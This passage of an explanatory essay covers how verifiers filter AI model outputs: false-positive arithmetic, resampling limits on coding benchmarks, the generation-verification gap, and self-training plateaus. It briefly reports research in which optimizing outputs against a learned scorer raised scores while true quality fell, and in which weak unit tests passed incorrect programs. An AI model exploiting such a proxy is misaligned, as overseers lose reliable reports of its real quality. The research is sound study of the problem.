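| 5% | 19 | 57 | 171 |
| 50% | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 95% | No verifier needed | No verifier needed | No verifier needed |

In the same terms, the consistency test in the SimpleQA study kept about 86% of Gemini 3 Pro's correct answers and 32% of its wrong ones, a ratio of about 2.7. This raised the odds that an answer was right from about 2.5:1 to about 6.8:1. The new odds exceed a penalty of 3 but not a penalty of 9, which is why the score changes sign between those columns.

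If the generator is weak, the verifier must be very selective for a high share of accepted outputs to be correct. For that share to be 95%, the odds that an accepted output is correct must be 19 to 1. A generator with 5% accuracy starts at odds of 1 to 19, so the verifier's true positive rate must be 361 times its false positive rate. If the verifier accepts half of the correct outputs, its false positive rate must be about 0.0014. Establishing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.0014 would take a test with about 2,200 incorrect outputs, even if the verifier accepted none of them.

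Combining several checks can produce such a ratio if their mistakes are independent. Three checks, each with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, would together accept 73% of valid outputs and 0.1% of errors, so 97% of the accepted outputs would be correct. But three verdicts from the same model are unlikely to be independent. Verifiers that check certificates avoid this problem because their FPR is zero or can be made tiny.

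The best threshold depends on the generator as well as the penalty. Suppose a verifier has a lenient setting, with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1, and a strict one, with a TPR of 0.5 and an FPR of 0.0014. With a penalty of 3 and a generator that is right half the time, the lenient setting averages 0.30 points per output and the strict one 0.25. If the generator is right only 5% of the time, the lenient setting averages −0.24 points and the strict one 0.02. Someone who replaces the generator should therefore choose the threshold again. They should also remeasure the error rates, because stronger generators make errors that are harder to catch.

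### Sampling until something passes

The strict setting accepts only about one in 38 outputs from the generator with 5% accuracy. Generating until one passes may be practical if each output takes little compute, but it doesn't make the output that passes any more reliable.

To see why, write A for a·TPR and B for (1 − a)·FPR. Each attempt produces an accepted correct output with probability A, an accepted wrong one with probability B, and otherwise leads to another attempt. If the attempts are independent, the probability that the first accepted output is correct is

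> A + (1 − A − B)·A + (1 − A − B)²·A + … = A/(A + B)

With the lenient setting and 5% accuracy, it takes about seven attempts on average to get an accepted output, which has the same 32% chance of being correct as before. That's much better than the 5% for an unchecked output, but more attempts won't raise it.

The calculation is for a single question. With a mixture of easy and hard questions, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls as the number of attempts increases. Suppose the generator is right 90% of the time on 50 easy questions and 5% of the time on 50 hard ones, and the verifier uses the lenient setting on both. The table shows what happens if we stop after a given number of attempts per question:

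| Attempts allowed | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share correct | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 42.8 | 5.3 | 89% | 37.5 | 27.0 |
| 2 | 52.0 | 9.4 | 85% | 42.6 | 23.7 |
| 3 | 55.0 | 13.0 | 81% | 42.0 | 16.1 |
| No limit | 65.5 | 34.5 | 65% | 30.9 | −38.2 |

Most of the easy questions get an accepted answer on the first attempt. Later attempts go mainly to the hard ones, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong than right. The best number of attempts is two at a penalty of 1 and one at a penalty of 3, even with unlimited compute for generating and checking.

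Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same pattern in generated programs. They used the original unit tests of two sets of programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP, as the verifier, then checked the accepted programs with much larger sets of tests that other researchers had since written for the same tasks. Some of the false positives failed on inputs such as an empty list, or were too slow for large inputs. One program that was supposed to pick out the positive numbers in a list also converted decimals to whole numbers. The original tests didn't detect this error because they contained only whole numbers.

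At a false-positive penalty of 4, the best number of attempts on HumanEval was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. At high enough penalties, it was best not to use some models at all. The risk of a false positive rose with the number of attempts, steeply for Llama-3.1-70B and more gradually for the Code Llama models. Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

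Among the programs that passed, weaker models also had a larger share of false positives. If a strong model's first attempt is right 85% of the time, and only 80% of a weak model's accepted programs are correct, the weak model can't catch up by making more attempts. Stroebl and colleagues found several models that couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o for this reason. The effect came largely from tasks with poor tests, which were common. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks they studied, fewer than 90% of the programs that passed were correct. These models are all old now, but the limit follows from the arithmetic and applies to any generator whose verifier has false positives.

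Using the original tests both to select programs and to score them would have hidden the problem, since every selected program passes. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), an early study of repeated sampling, had already reported that software tests can pass incorrect programs and fail correct ones. The study drew 10,000 samples per mathematics problem, and for many problems correct solutions were rare. With so many samples, recognizing a correct answer is often harder than producing one.

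More samples do help if they are used to raise the standard for acceptance. One way is to generate N outputs and keep only the one with the highest score. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) analyses a simple version of this method in which the scores have a correlation of ρ with the outputs' true quality. The expected gain in quality is then ρ times the gain from a perfect scorer. In a simulation with N = 4,096 and ρ = 0.5, the imperfect scorer achieved 50.2% of the perfect scorer's gain. If quality follows a bell curve, a perfect scorer would achieve the same gain with about 18 outputs.

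This may be too optimistic for large N, because it assumes that scores remain equally informative among the highest-scoring outputs. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* also cites experiments in which Gao and colleagues optimized a model's outputs against a learned scorer. The scores kept rising, but true quality rose at first and then fell.

### Training a model on the outputs it accepts

One can train the generator on the outputs that pass verification instead of filtering its outputs every time. If the model is its own verifier, it answers many questions, judges its answers, and trains on the ones it accepts. This seems to allow improvement without new labels.

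Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define a quantity that measures how much such filtering can help. Let J(f) be the average quality of the outputs of a generator f. A verifier g gives each output a score, and a rule turns the scores into weights, such as 1 for outputs above a threshold and 0 for the rest. Let f[g] be the generator's distribution after applying these weights to the possible answers to each question. The generation-verification gap is

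> gap(f, g) = J(f[g]) − J(f)

For answers that are either right or wrong, the gap is Lu and colleagues' verifier gain, calculated for each question and then averaged. In one example, a model gives five answers to the question of how much someone earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. Three are right. The verifier accepts two of the right answers and one wrong one, so accuracy rises from 60% for all five answers to 66.7% for the accepted ones, a gap of 6.7 percentage points.

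Averaging this way keeps a verifier from scoring higher just by discarding hard questions. The gap is zero on any question that the model always gets right or always gets wrong, whatever the verifier does. It can be negative if the verifier rejects right answers more often than wrong ones.

A very accurate generator can't have a large gap, so Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides each question's gap by the room left for improvement. In the babysitting example, the relative gap is 6.7 out of a possible 40 points, or 17%. They measured both gaps on base models from several families, mostly with 128 answers per question. On two sets of mathematics problems, the relative gap rose steadily with the computation used in pretraining, provided that the model reasoned before scoring an answer from 1 to 10. The rise looked roughly linear in the logarithm of that computation,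 though they offer this only as a conjecture. The absolute gap showed no such trend, and for the smallest models it was usually zero or negative.

Models can also check each other's answers. When Qwen2-72B judged the 0.5-billion-parameter version's answers by the probability it assigned to "correct", the smaller model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose by 25 percentage points. Qwen2-72B gained only 2.4 points from judging its own answers, and lost 4 when the smaller model judged them. Verification therefore helps more when the verifier is stronger and the generator is weaker.

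Some tasks showed almost no gap. On Natural Questions, a set of trivia questions, Qwen2 models were right 6.5% to 41.5% of the time, and filtering their answers changed accuracy by less than one point. This is compatible with Davidson and colleagues' finding that models learn to verify facts before they can state them, because self-improvement requires a model to reject its own errors.

The results on Sudoku were more surprising, since completed grids are easy to check, although a model still has to carry out the check correctly. Song and colleagues used 4×4 puzzles. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of them, and filtering its answers raised this to 25.8%. The smaller Qwen2 models gained nothing from filtering.

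### When the gains stop

Song and colleagues repeated the cycle of answering, filtering and training with Qwen1.5 models. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar speed for models of different sizes. Part of the measured improvement in the first round came only from the models learning to put their answers in the format the benchmark expected.

A simple calculation suggests why the gap closes. Take a generator with 5% accuracy and a verifier with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.1. One round of perfect training on the accepted outputs raises accuracy to 32%, the same as sampling from the original generator until an output passes. If the verifier always gives the same verdict on the same output, it now accepts everything the generator produces, so a second round changes nothing.

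If the verifier's mistakes were instead random and independent in each round, every round would multiply the odds of being right by nine, and accuracy would rise from 5% to 32%, then 81%, then 97%. Real verifiers are somewhere in between, but models that repeat their mistakes will be closer to the first case. Neither calculation allows for learning that carries over to new questions. A model that practises on easy problems could in principle get better at hard ones and might then exceed this limit, but Song and colleagues say they didn't observe that in their experiments.

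Self-training also makes outputs less varied. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k answers is right. For example, a model might answer one question correctly 10% of the time and another 60% of the time. Suppose training makes it always give its most common answer to each question, which is wrong for the first and right for the second. Its average accuracy with one attempt per question rises from 35% to 50%, but its pass@50 falls from nearly 100% to 50% because it no longer answers the first question correctly.

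Song and colleagues found that pass@k rose with training when k was small and fell when k was large. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports the same pattern for other small models, though the fall at large k was slight. It suggests that the loss of variety may explain the plateau.

A better verifier may not prevent this loss. *Phantom Gains* (2026) reviews work in which models trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checkable answers did worse than their base models at large k. It also describes a theory of self-improvement as "sharpening", in which the model shifts probability towards answers that were already likely. On that account, training makes good answers more frequent without adding new ones. This still helps someone who will ask only once, but someone who has a reliable verifier and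 can sample many answers may be better off with the base model.

The source of the practice problems also matters. *AERO* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes its own problems and learns from them without outside labels. Its gains levelled off by the fifth round, most clearly for a model with 3 billion parameters. *AERO* attributes this to that model's limited capacity and to many of its problems being too easy or too hard to learn from.

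Outside checks can help models keep improving for longer. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, finds that the strongest examples of self-improvement tend to have the most reliable verifiers, such as proof checkers and code execution, though it describes this as a qualitative pattern rather than a measured law. The survey also cites an experiment in which models criticized and revised their own work for ten rounds. Without outside information, the amount of new content in each revision fell by 55%. Adding one verification step in the third round made it rise again.

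*Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) gives an example without a plateau. A model wrote small simulations of cause and effect, a program rejected those that were invalid or wouldn't run, and running the rest produced questions with computed answers. Within the range tested, performance kept improving as the amount of this training data grew. But the experiment covered only one round of self-improvement, so it doesn't show what would happen over many. According to the paper, gains should stop when newly accepted simulations contain nothing new to learn. The verifier can't prevent this because it checks only whether a simulation works, not whether it is realistic or different from the others.
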